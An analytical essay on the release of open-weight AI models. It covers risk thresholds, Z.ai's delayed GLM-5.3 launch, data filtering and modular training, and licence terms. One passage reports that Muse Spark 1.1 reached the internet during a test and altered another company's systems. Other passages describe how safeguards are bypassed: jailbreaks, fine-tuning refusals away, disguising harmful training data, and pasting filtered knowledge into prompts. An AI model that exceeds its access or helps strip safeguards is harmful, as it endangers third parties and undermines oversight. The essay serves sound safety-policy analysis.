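The policy partly addresses accumulating risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will record the marginal and cumulative contribution of each release, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. Any model that equals or exceeds the best open one also needs a red-line analysis, so DeepSeek could not keep raising the open frontier in small steps without checking the total risk.

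But L1 has no such check. Suppose the red line on some test is 70 and another company publishes a model that scores 75. DeepSeek could then treat its own model that scores 72 as L1 and release it under the standard procedure. This may add little risk, but it would put another dangerous model into circulation and make any later attempt to limit access harder.

Whether a model counts as L3 also depends on other companies' models. Closed models keep improving, so a candidate that would be L3 today could be L2 in a few months without any change to its weights. If open models are about six months behind, most DeepSeek releases would never reach L3 unless they were unusually strong in one risk area. The red-line analysis at L2 will therefore probably matter more in practice than the strict L3 rule, which attracted most of the headlines.

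### How large a safety margin should be

DeepSeek requires the L3 margin to be documented internally but has not said how large it must be. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses. Outsiders would have to trust that the margin was adequate.

A margin has to cover at least two kinds of error. The first is chance variation in the test score, which can be about nine points in either direction on a test with around 100 questions. The second is the improvement that a determined attacker could get and the developer did not. This improvement can be large, as the tests of gpt-oss with and without its refusals showed. If the red line is 70 and the model scores 60, chance variation alone could put its true score at 69, which leaves only one point for an attacker's improvements. The developer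 would need either a lower score or a much longer test.

*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template policy published by METR, sets margins according to how uncertain the test results are. This is better than using one fixed margin for every test, though a developer still has to choose the red line.

When the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Further training usually restores an ability that has been removed from a finished model. 观察者网 reports that two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, have nevertheless announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release.

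### Thresholds at OpenAI and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is closer to an absolute limit than DeepSeek's levels, because it describes what a novice could do with the model. OpenAI's policy requires strong safeguards at that level, and a developer that releases the weights can hardly meet that requirement with refusals and server filters.

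Even this limit depends partly on competitors. The April 2025 version of the policy applies the marginal risk argument by allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

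Meta, the leading Western publisher of open weights in February 2025, had a framework that month that classified models by how much they would help someone carry out a defined catastrophe. If a model would help significantly but not enough to make the catastrophe possible, Meta classes it as high risk, restricts it to a core research team and does not release it until safeguards reduce the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe, Meta stops development. Because of the word "uniquely", a model might not meet this second threshold if other available means, including other models, could also enable the catastrophe.

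All three companies leave important decisions to internal judgement. DeepSeek has not published the size of its margin, and OpenAI has not published the test scores that would count as High. For a model that might help amateurs make biological weapons, OpenAI's definition is probably the best starting point of the three, because it specifies who might be helped and what harm they could cause. The developer would still need to add worst-case fine-tuning, a margin for error and a check on accumulating risk.

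### What the policies say about licences

DeepSeek's policy comes closest to treating a licence as a safeguard. 程 reports that DeepSeek's measures for open-weight releases include licence and acceptable use terms covering all the identified hazards. But these terms do not lower a model's level, and they are not among the specific conditions for publishing an L2 model. At L2, DeepSeek prioritises measures that still work after release, and removing dangerous training data fits that description much better than a licence does.

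To adopt the terms, DeepSeek would also have to change its usual licence or publish a separate use policy, because it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which forbids no particular use. A user who had accepted only the MIT licence might not be bound by a separate policy.

Neither OpenAI's threshold nor Meta's depends on whether the licence permits commercial use, so a non-commercial licence would not allow either company to release a model it had judged too dangerous. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence, and a ban on commercial use would not have changed the result of its worst-case test. Brooks mentions commercial restrictions on frontier open models, but he attributes them to the cost of building the models and worries that they would make users dependent on the developer.

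## Choosing between a licence and other limits on access

A developer that does not want to publish a model under a permissive licence has options besides a non-commercial licence or complete secrecy. It can delay releasing the weights, give them only to researchers it has vetted, host the model on its own servers for people to use and fine-tune, or publish a version trained without the most dangerous material. The table compares these options for a model that might help with biological weapons.

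| Option | What it mainly prevents | What it costs | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial download | Paid hosting and products from firms that obey the licence | Businesses, including defenders, need permission | Download, alter and run the model |
| Delayed download | Misuse of the weights during the delay | Everyone waits | Anything, once the weights are public |
| Weights for vetted researchers only | Downloads by strangers | Most users get nothing, and someone has to judge the applicants | Get a copy from a careless, dishonest or hacked recipient |
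| Monitored access with hosted fine-tuning | Unobserved use and permanent copies | Users depend on the developer and send it their data | Evade the filters or disguise harmful training data |
| Download without the dangerous knowledge | Getting dangerous facts straight from the model | The developer must plan it before training, and some legitimate biology suffers | Retrain the model on the missing material, or paste it into a question |

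The non-commercial download is the only one of the five options that gives everyone the full weights, including all of the model's knowledge, from the first day. A developer can add a non-commercial licence to any of the other options, but should not expect it to replace the limits they impose.

### Access without a public download

Monitored access, the first step in the staged release that Thinking Machines proposes, lets defenders prepare before the public gets the model.

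Hosted fine-tuning gives users more freedom than ordinary API access. A customer sends training data to the developer's servers, which adjust a copy of the model. The customer can then use that copy but doesn't receive the weights. On Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted fine-tuning service, customers can also write the program that controls the training. The company acknowledges that hosted fine-tuning also allows more misuse, but considers it safer than letting people download the weights, because the host can monitor customers and cut them off.

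A customer might disguise harmful training data as harmless, and Casper and colleagues list detecting such data as an unsolved problem. A host could partly make up for this by testing each altered copy on dangerous biology before letting the customer use it, which a developer cannot do with a copy on someone else's machine.

Defenders can do a lot with a model without having its weights. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic used a programme called Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic itself, states that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

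But defenders outside such a programme can be refused help when they need it most. Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 during its breach because safeguards on US frontier models had blocked its requests, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. A developer that relies on monitored access therefore needs a quick way to approve legitimate users. This is probably easier in biology than in cybersecurity, because almost every organisation has software to defend, while far fewer develop vaccines or screen DNA orders.

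Some safety research needs the weights themselves. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open models directly. A developer can support such work by giving the file to a few vetted laboratories, but every extra copy is another chance of a leak. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

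1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. With 668, the number of access requests Meta had granted for OPT-175B by July 2022, it is about 49%. Vetting can work for a small programme, but it becomes unreliable at the scale that made Meta's early releases useful to so many universities. The developer could lower the risk by having researchers work on its own secure machines, though this would make them less independent.

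Engineers have also proposed split deployment, in which the user's computer runs some of a model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. This adds delay, because the two machines must exchange data for every piece of text, and Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Other proposals tie a model to particular secure chips, which requires specialised hardware, or run it in encrypted form, which current methods can do only for models with tens of millions of weights. None of these is yet a practical way to release a frontier model.

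### Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3

A delay helps most when defenders can use the time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company had made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, mainly to improve its coding. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on finding and confirming software flaws than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on this benchmark, CyberGym, compared with the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

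Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. A group of launch partners would get access first. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. The company also promised to audit selected open-source projects for flaws.

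Z.ai described three main protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and users can undo it. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, which also requires a service that someone controls. According to Axios, the company acknowledged on X that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

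Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news article, gives the minimum size as 217 gigabytes, so an individual could run a compressed copy on an expensive workstation. Hugging Face's page for the model later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Some downloads were probably repeats, but there were far too many copies to recall.

The two-week delay added little to the warning defenders already had. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, about 18 weeks before Z.ai's announcement, so the delay extended the gap between the closed model and a roughly similar open one from 18 weeks to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six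 to ten months. If the gap keeps shrinking, deliberate delays by open developers will matter more, but they will have to be much longer than two weeks to make up for the lost time.

Z.ai also announced an approximate release date before it had finished its assessments. Under the approach Thinking Machines recommends, a developer would wait until the evidence supported the release. Announcing a date early lets partners plan, but it gives the developer a reason to publish even if the assessment results are disappointing.

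### The dispute over the release

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes this warning but suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites a joint US and UK evaluation from July in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. But K3 scored only 32.2% in Z.ai's ExploitBench results, so its failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

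Anthropic's report of 29 September was the most detailed criticism. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but conceded that defenders could benefit too. Earlier in September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

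Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison favours closed models because nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Claude to stop refusing. The bypass rates matter mainly for people with little technical skill who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting provider, since a skilled attacker can remove the refusals. On this evidence, the two weeks of strengthening did little to stop the less skilled users.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argued that the predicted harm had not arrived. More than a month after the release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous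 about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Lambert also described an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. He argued that an attacker still has to get people to visit the site, so finding the flaw is only one step in causing harm. This is a fair reply to the most dramatic predictions. But we can't isolate the effect of GLM-5.3 by looking at the quiet September or the bad October, because attackers and defenders were also using other models.

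The case is a poor guide to biological risk in one important respect. We can learn something from a month or two of experience with cyberattacks because they are frequent, but almost nothing from a month without an AI-assisted pandemic.

Two weeks would also add little to society's preparations for a pandemic. If an open model would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, as in Greenblatt's estimate, delaying it by 14 days would avoid about 3,800 deaths (100,000 × 14/365), assuming no rival released an equivalent model first. That is a large number, but the delay would not reduce the annual risk afterwards unless somebody used it to improve defences or decide against the release. Z.ai's model card reports no test of biological weapons risk and no worst-case fine-tuning test.

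### Meta's change of course on Muse Spark

Developers also withhold and release weights for reasons that have little to do with danger. Meta had published its Llama models for years but initially kept its newer Muse Spark models closed. In August 2026, it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

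Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* interprets both decisions as commercial. On this account, Meta closed its models to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, then changed course because running AI had become expensive and business customers wanted models they could control. Meta can afford to give models away because it earns most of its money from advertising. If this account is right, the change is weak evidence that the weights had become safer to publish.

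MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to treating the closed Muse Spark 1.1 and the open-weight version 1.2 differently. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta should test version 1.2 just as rigorously, even though people could later remove its safeguards. Equal testing is a sound minimum, but a model whose weights will be public needs more testing than a closed one, because the developer cannot correct its mistakes after release.

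A developer can also keep its largest model closed and publish a smaller one trained on the larger model's outputs. Meta trained Muse Glimmer this way, using the outputs of Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer runs on a single chip, so a ban on paid hosting would do little to prevent its misuse. The developer would therefore have to keep dangerous biology out of the outputs it used for training.

### How developers leave dangerous knowledge out

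Keeping a model from learning dangerous material is more promising than trying to remove it afterwards. Data filtering does this in four steps:

1. Specialists decide which subjects are dangerous and collect examples and characteristic terms.
2. A fast program searches every training document for those terms and sets aside the ones that might be a problem.
3. A slower program, itself a small language model, reads those documents and judges which ones are really about the dangerous subject.
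4. The developer removes the documents that fail and trains the new model from scratch on the rest.

Checking in two stages saves money because the slower program reads only a small part of the collection. Casper and colleagues report that filtering of this kind used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Errors are a bigger problem. If one document in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless ones, it will discard about 100 harmless documents for every dangerous one. A stricter test for danger would spare more harmless documents but miss more dangerous ones. A developer may learn that it chose the wrong balance only at the end of an expensive training run.

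O'Brien and colleagues tested the method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which shares several co-authors with Casper's paper. They trained a series of models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about biological threats than the others and did as well on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as earlier defences added after training. This is probably because a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time, instead of recovering knowledge already in its weights.

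This protects better than any licence against someone who already has the file, but even 10,000 steps may take little money or time. Collecting suitable text may be harder, though a skilled group could probably manage it. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much of a barrier this is.

Filtering has also failed in practice, according to Casper and colleagues, who report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss. They say that comparisons are difficult because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. They read the research as showing that filtering works better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a narrow topic. That makes the choice harder, because removing a whole field also removes knowledge that doctors and biologists want.

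It is also unclear how well the results apply to the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Thinking Machines is hopeful because much of biology consists of specific experimental findings that are hard to deduce, but it calls whether filtering will work at that scale an open question.

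### Why supplying the information defeats the filter

Putting the missing information into the prompt is a simpler way round the filter than retraining the model. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment mentioned earlier, a model answered questions about biological threats from a supplied textbook or paper. The filter removed facts from the training data but left the model's ability to read and reason, which the developer wants to keep. A model that can explain an unfamiliar paper on plant genetics can also explain one on a pathogen.

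A web search tool can supply such texts automatically. The developer could block or filter the search on a hosted service, but not on a downloaded copy.

Filtering still makes misuse somewhat harder, because the user or the model has to find the right document, recognise that it is reliable and notice what it leaves out. Human experts are better than beginners at searching for information in their own field. Casper and colleagues suggest the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large ones. A model without the background knowledge might also be worse at working out why an experiment had failed if no document described that failure.

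How much protection filtering gives once a model has web access depends on what is already public. If a search engine can find papers containing the dangerous details, a filtered model may be nearly as helpful as an unfiltered one. If the details are scattered across hundreds of documents, or mostly unwritten, filtering protects more. A developer that publishes filtered weights should measure this by repeating its worst-case fine-tuning test with the model given search tools and relevant papers.

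### Modular training

Data filtering gives a developer a single model that nobody can use for the excluded subject, which is a problem if vaccine researchers need that knowledge. Modular training, which Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on, is a possible solution. The aim is to gather the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove before publishing the weights.

In one form, called gradient routing, the developer reserves some of the weights for the dangerous subject. Training then proceeds as usual, except that documents labelled as dangerous adjust only the reserved weights, while other documents can adjust the rest. Afterwards, the developer deletes the reserved weights and publishes what remains. It can keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users, without a second training run.

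Gradient routing may also tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering. When a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it like any other. In gradient routing, the reserved weights already handle that subject, so they tend to absorb much of what the model learns from the missed document, and the developer later deletes those weights.

Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). In one experiment they trained a small model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many steps of further training as it did when the researchers had tried to remove it after training.

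These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. Biology as a whole is easier to label than the parts of virology that might help an attacker, and seven times a low number of steps may still take little compute. Modular training also doesn't stop the published model from using a paper that the user puts in the prompt. The complete model is still worth stealing, so the developer has to protect it as carefully as any other dangerous closed model.

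### Precedents from biology models

Developers of specialised biology models, which learn from protein structures or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, faced these choices earlier than most chatbot developers. These models are less useful to a novice, who would not know what to ask for, but they might help an expert design or alter something dangerous.

Google DeepMind combined vetting with a non-commercial restriction for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. When the company described the model in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website with limited functions, and many scientists complained that they could not check the work. In November the company published the code and offered academics the weights on request for non-commercial use, with each application decided at its discretion. The restriction also protected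 the business of Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses the technology to develop drugs.

In the same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy, under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone whom Google DeepMind turned away, for commercial or safety reasons, could use Boltz-1 instead. AlphaFold 3 shows that a developer can screen requests for access to a popular scientific tool, but that screening protects little once a good substitute is public.

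The Arc Institute and its partners made almost the opposite choice for Evo 2 in 2025. They trained the model on DNA from a very wide range of organisms but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They published the weights under a permissive licence. As intended, the original model performed poorly on the excluded viruses.

Later tests showed that the exclusion was only partly effective. Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and its predictions improved even for related viruses that were not in the new data. Wei and colleagues (2025) also recovered some of the missing ability with limited further training, and found that the original model already contained some useful information about the excluded viruses. The recovered abilities were modest, and predicting features of a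 virus is far from making one. But the results fit the view that narrow exclusions are fragile, because Evo 2 had learned a great deal about closely related biology.

EvolutionaryScale combined several limits when it released ESM3, a model for designing proteins, in 2024. It published only the smallest version, with 1.4 billion weights, under a non-commercial licence, and offered the larger versions through a hosted service. The company had filtered the published version's training data to remove viral proteins and proteins from a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins. It also removed related keywords that users might have put in their requests. In the company's tests, the published model was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but remained competitive on other proteins.

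ESM3 is the closest precedent for a developer that wants to use a non-commercial licence as part of a safety plan. The filter limited what the small published model could do at release, and the hosted service kept the strongest versions under the company's control. The licence mainly kept other firms from selling products based on the small model. Someone who tried to retrain that model on viral proteins for a harmful purpose would fail only if they lacked adequate data or skill, or if the model itself was not capable enough.

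## Writing the licence

A developer that has found the weights safe enough to publish but still wants to limit their use has to write those limits into a licence. It must decide who may use the weights, what counts as commercial use, whether the terms cover fine-tuned copies and outputs, who may host the model, which purposes to forbid and when the permission ends.

Four Chinese licences from 2026 differ widely on these points. Brand and Lambert (2026) observe in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that the leading Chinese developers have become more restrictive in 2026, while Google and Meta have moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The public licence database ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces the full M2.7 licence in its entry *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, and MiniMax publishes the M3 licence with the model. Willison quotes the key clause of the K3 licence in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*,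 and Brand and Lambert quote the key clause of the GLM-5.3 licence.

| Licence | Who has to ask | What they need | Whose revenue counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Anyone making commercial use | Written permission | No revenue threshold |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users above $20 million a year | Written permission (below the threshold, a one-time notice is enough) | The products and services that use the model |
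| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses above $20 million in any 12 months | A separate agreement with Moonshot AI | The company and its affiliates |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosting businesses above $10 billion in any 12 months | A pass in Z.ai's security review | The company and its affiliates |

### Who may use the weights

The M2.7 licence lets anyone who obtains a copy of the model use, alter and share it for non-commercial purposes. It expressly permits personal use, and non-commercial research and education by non-profit organisations, academic institutions and researchers. An earlier Z.ai licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *GLM-130B License* reproduces, covered only non-commercial research, so a hobbyist who used GLM-130B to write stories would have broken its terms.

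Mistral AI's licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, excludes people according to where they work. Willison quotes a clause that removes all rights if the user's company or employer had revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. Read literally, the clause bars an engineer at a large firm from trying the model at home. It might also bar an academic at a large university, depending on whether the university's income counts as revenue. A test based on the employer is easy to apply, but it doesn't take into account what the person wants to do with the model.

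### What counts as commercial

The M2.7 licence defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It gives three examples: charging for a product or service that relies on the model, making commercial use of an API for it, and deploying a fine-tuned copy for any commercial purpose. Because of the word "primarily", whether a use counts as commercial depends on the user's motives, which are hard to establish and can change.

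A university group might fine-tune M2.7 to summarise scientific papers and later found a company to sell the tool. The group can do the original research freely, and the company clearly needs permission once it starts selling. The licence is harder to apply in between, when the group is still publishing papers but has begun talking to investors. It allows free modification "solely" for personal use or for non-commercial research and education, so a group that already plans a company might be in breach before it earns anything. A developer could avoid this problem by naming a definite event, such as the first sale, after which the company has a few months to get permission.

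The other licences would restrict the spin-off less. M3's licence would require only a notice unless the spin-off's products earned more than $20 million a year. The clauses in the K3 and GLM-5.3 licences would not affect the spin-off unless it or an affiliate ran a large hosting business.

A company's internal safety research is harder to classify. Suppose a firm that screens DNA orders tests M2.7 to learn what kinds of misuse to prepare for. The licence permits non-commercial research by "researchers", which might include the firm's staff. But the firm sells screening, so MiniMax could call any improvement to it a commercial advantage. An outside company that charges for safety tests is plainly offering a service for a fee. A developer that wants its licence to reduce misuse should encourage all of this work. The licence would need only one sentence permitting anyone, paid or unpaid, to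 test the model's safety and develop defences against its misuse.

The M2.7 licence conflicts with itself when a charity hosts the model for schools and charges only enough to pay for its servers. It permits educational use by non-profits, but it also lists services offered for a fee as commercial. A developer could resolve this conflict by exempting charges that only recover costs.

That exemption would be fair to the charity, but it would do nothing to prevent misuse. A novice seeking help with a weapon could use the charity's service as easily as a company's. A hobbyist who let strangers use the model for free would probably not be using it commercially. A developer worried about hosted access therefore needs a rule that covers both free and paid hosting.

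### Fine-tuned copies and outputs

All four licences cover modified copies. Without such a term, a hosting provider could fine-tune the model slightly and sell the result as its own.

Neither MiniMax licence text has a rule about removing safety training. It appears that a person may remove M2.7's refusals and publish the altered copy free of charge if they keep the required notices. After MiniMax released H3, a video model, the creator of an "uncensored" version of another video model asked the company about making one of H3 and hosting it on a website. A clause against publishing such copies would address misuse more directly than a ban on selling them, and it would give the developer a reason to request their removal. It would need an exception for researchers who study refusals in private.

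The treatment of outputs has caused more confusion. A user opened the public discussion of the M2.7 licence by asking whether they needed permission to use the model to write a commercial application. Ryan Lee, representing MiniMax, replied that personal use was free and that businesses should contact the company. His reply does not settle the case of a person who writes an application at home and later sells it. The licence allows personal "development of applications" but forbids use intended mainly to make money.

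Some users went further and argued that a bug fix written with M2.7 at the weekend would put illegal code into Linux, because companies use Linux commercially. That is probably an exaggeration, since the licence restricts use of the model and works derived from it but does not mention rights in the outputs. But the M3 licence kept the same definition of commercial use, and another user soon asked MiniMax for the correct interpretation and clearer wording.

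The terms that Databricks publishes for its hosted Kimi models bar customers from using outputs to build or improve any product or AI system that competes with the Kimi models. Distillation could spread dangerous knowledge from one model to another, but this clause would allow a customer to train an unsafe model as long as it did not compete with Kimi. A clause aimed at misuse would instead require anyone who trains a model on the outputs to place the same use restrictions on the new model.

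### Who may host the model, and why developers restrict it

MiniMax said it restricted commercial use of M2.7 mainly because of poor hosting by other companies. Lee wrote that these companies had offered badly compressed or wrongly configured copies under MiniMax's name, and sometimes different models altogether, and that disappointed users then blamed MiniMax. He also described the licence as an attempt to balance open-source values with "business sustainability", and said some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all.

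These reasons concern reputation and revenue, not misuse. Several users replied that MiniMax could protect its reputation through its trademark, by letting anyone host the model but allowing only hosts that met its quality standards to use the MiniMax name. This would fit Lee's complaint better than a ban on commercial use, though it would not bring in money.

MiniMax then relaxed its terms for M3, and users thanked the company for listening. The new text still opens with a remnant of the old one, a sentence that gives permission only for non-commercial purposes, even though a later condition sets out how to use the model commercially.

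Moonshot AI does not appear to have given a public reason for K3's hosting clause. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reads it as a way to recover the cost of training while other companies supply the computers needed to meet demand. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals with US Tech Giants* supports that reading and reports that the Chinese IT firm Chinasoft International has said it has a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot. The clause is therefore probably about competition and revenue.

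Small differences in wording change who has to negotiate. Suppose a hosting company earns $15 million a year, all from services that use the model, and its parent company earns another $30 million. The host would need an agreement under K3's clause, which adds the two together, but would only have to send a notice under M3's, which counts only the $15 million. K3's clause also requires a qualifying company to have an agreement before it uses the model for "any commercial purpose". Read literally, this means a large cloud company would need an agreement even to use K3 in its own offices.

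Revenue gates are poorly suited to preventing misuse, because a small host with no monitoring can offer the model freely while a large one with a security department has to negotiate a licence.

However, a required agreement could serve other purposes. Interconnected points out that US courts might treat a simple download as an exempt transfer of information, whereas a contract between a US host and Moonshot is a transaction that the government could block more easily. A developer could also use the contract to require safeguards, though K3's clause does not specify any.

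GLM-5.3's clause sounds more like a safety measure because it requires a security review. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights over the model's cyber abilities. But Z.ai does not explain the clause in its model card, and the $10 billion threshold makes it an odd way to prevent misuse. The clause covers only the largest cloud companies, which probably already have some of the best security. Hosts below that size can sell access to GLM-5.3 without a review.

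The clause has other gaps. According to Noze, an Italian website, the clause does not cover companies that build the model into specific features of a product, or that only relay requests to another host. KIberblick notes that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under the MIT licence, so anyone can host it without a review. Brand and Lambert write that the GLM-5.3 licence does not define "affiliates", although the equivalent term in the Chinese version has a meaning in Chinese law. A start-up partly owned by a large technology company might not know whether it needs the review. The clause may serve security, give Z.ai bargaining power over the largest hosts, or both.

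MiniMax came closer to a rule on safe hosting with H3. People in the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US need a formal licence to run the weights, and MiniMax offers one to applicants that commit to legal controls and safeguards. The company's reasons are mostly legal, including uncertain regulation and a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. But one reason relates to misuse, since MiniMax says it can enforce protections for minors and limits on content only on its own servers.

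The condition is useful only if somebody checks the safeguards. In the H3 discussion, one user asked how MiniMax would verify them, noting that people in the excluded countries could still download the file. A reply apparently from Lee told another user that applicants would get access automatically. A developer adapting this approach to biological risk should drop the geographical limits, and could require every public host, free or paid, to filter dangerous biology requests, keep records and act on signs of misuse.

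### Which purposes to forbid

Both MiniMax language-model licences forbid illegal content, support for any military purpose, harm to minors, false information intended to cause harm, and the promotion of discrimination or hate speech. In the M2.7 discussion, Lee explained the commercial terms but gave no reason for these restrictions.

A use restriction targets misuse more directly than a commercial ban because it forbids the harmful act itself. A graduate researcher working on a weapon at home would break a ban on weapons work but not a commercial ban, while a firm selling a harmless study aid would break only the commercial ban. MiniMax's licence also forbids users to "allow others" to use the model for the listed purposes, which gives anyone hosting the model a contractual reason to cut off a suspicious customer.

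But MiniMax's list does not name biological weapons. The ban on illegal content depends on local law, and much scientific advice that could help an attacker is legal to produce. The military ban would cover a state weapons programme but perhaps not a terrorist. It would also stop an army laboratory from using the model to develop a vaccine.

A developer concerned about this danger should name it in the licence. A clause could forbid anyone to use the model, a modified copy or its outputs to develop, produce, acquire or use a biological weapon, or to knowingly help someone else do so. An exception could protect work on detection, treatment and defence. An attacker could falsely claim the exception, but without it the clause might discourage vaccine makers and screening firms. The word "knowingly" protects a host that a customer has deceived. But the clause would not require the host to look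 for misuse, so the developer would still need the separate hosting rule.

Attackers are unlikely to obey even a well-written clause, so its value depends mostly on whether hosts and websites use it to refuse service or remove copies.

### When the licence ends

The M2.7 licence has no termination clause. It grants permission subject to conditions, so a user who breaks one presumably loses that permission, but it is unclear from the text whether correcting the breach restores it. The licence also gives MiniMax no express right to withdraw permission from users who comply. If later tests showed that M2.7 was more dangerous than MiniMax had thought, the company might have no contractual way to make compliant hosts stop offering it.

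The GLM-130B licence was revocable, and Meta could end the OPT-175B licence at any time by giving notice. Such terms let a developer respond to new evidence, but they make a model unattractive to a university or business that expects to build on it for years. As a compromise, the developer could let private research continue for as long as the user complies, but reserve the right to suspend public hosting if new evidence shows a serious danger. The licence could end immediately if the user does weapons work, but allow time to correct a minor breach, such as a missing notice.

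The licence also needs a clear version and date. Users found that MiniMax had posted different terms for M2.7 about six hours before its public release. Some thought the earlier terms were more reasonable.

### Why open-source advocates object to both kinds of restriction

Bans on weapons work and on commercial use both conflict with the Open Source Definition because they restrict what the software can be used for. Many advocates see the freedom to use software for any purpose as the basis of open source, and do not want each developer to decide which purposes are acceptable. Noze says GLM-5.3's licence also falls outside the definition, because its security review makes permission for a use depend on Z.ai's discretion.

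Restrictions can also make it harder to combine work from different projects. One participant in the M2.7 discussion argued that the military ban conflicts with the GPL, a common free-software licence that forbids adding further restrictions. The conflict would affect code written by M2.7 only if the licence covered outputs, which is unclear. That uncertainty alone can drive people away, and another participant who liked the model said they might switch to a different one "just to be sure".

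Even a mild condition can lead people to dispute whether a licence is open source. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 licence required products above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Stef saw people call this condition incompatible with the Open Source Definition and asked members of an open-source licensing mailing list for their opinion in *A new kind of badgeware license*.

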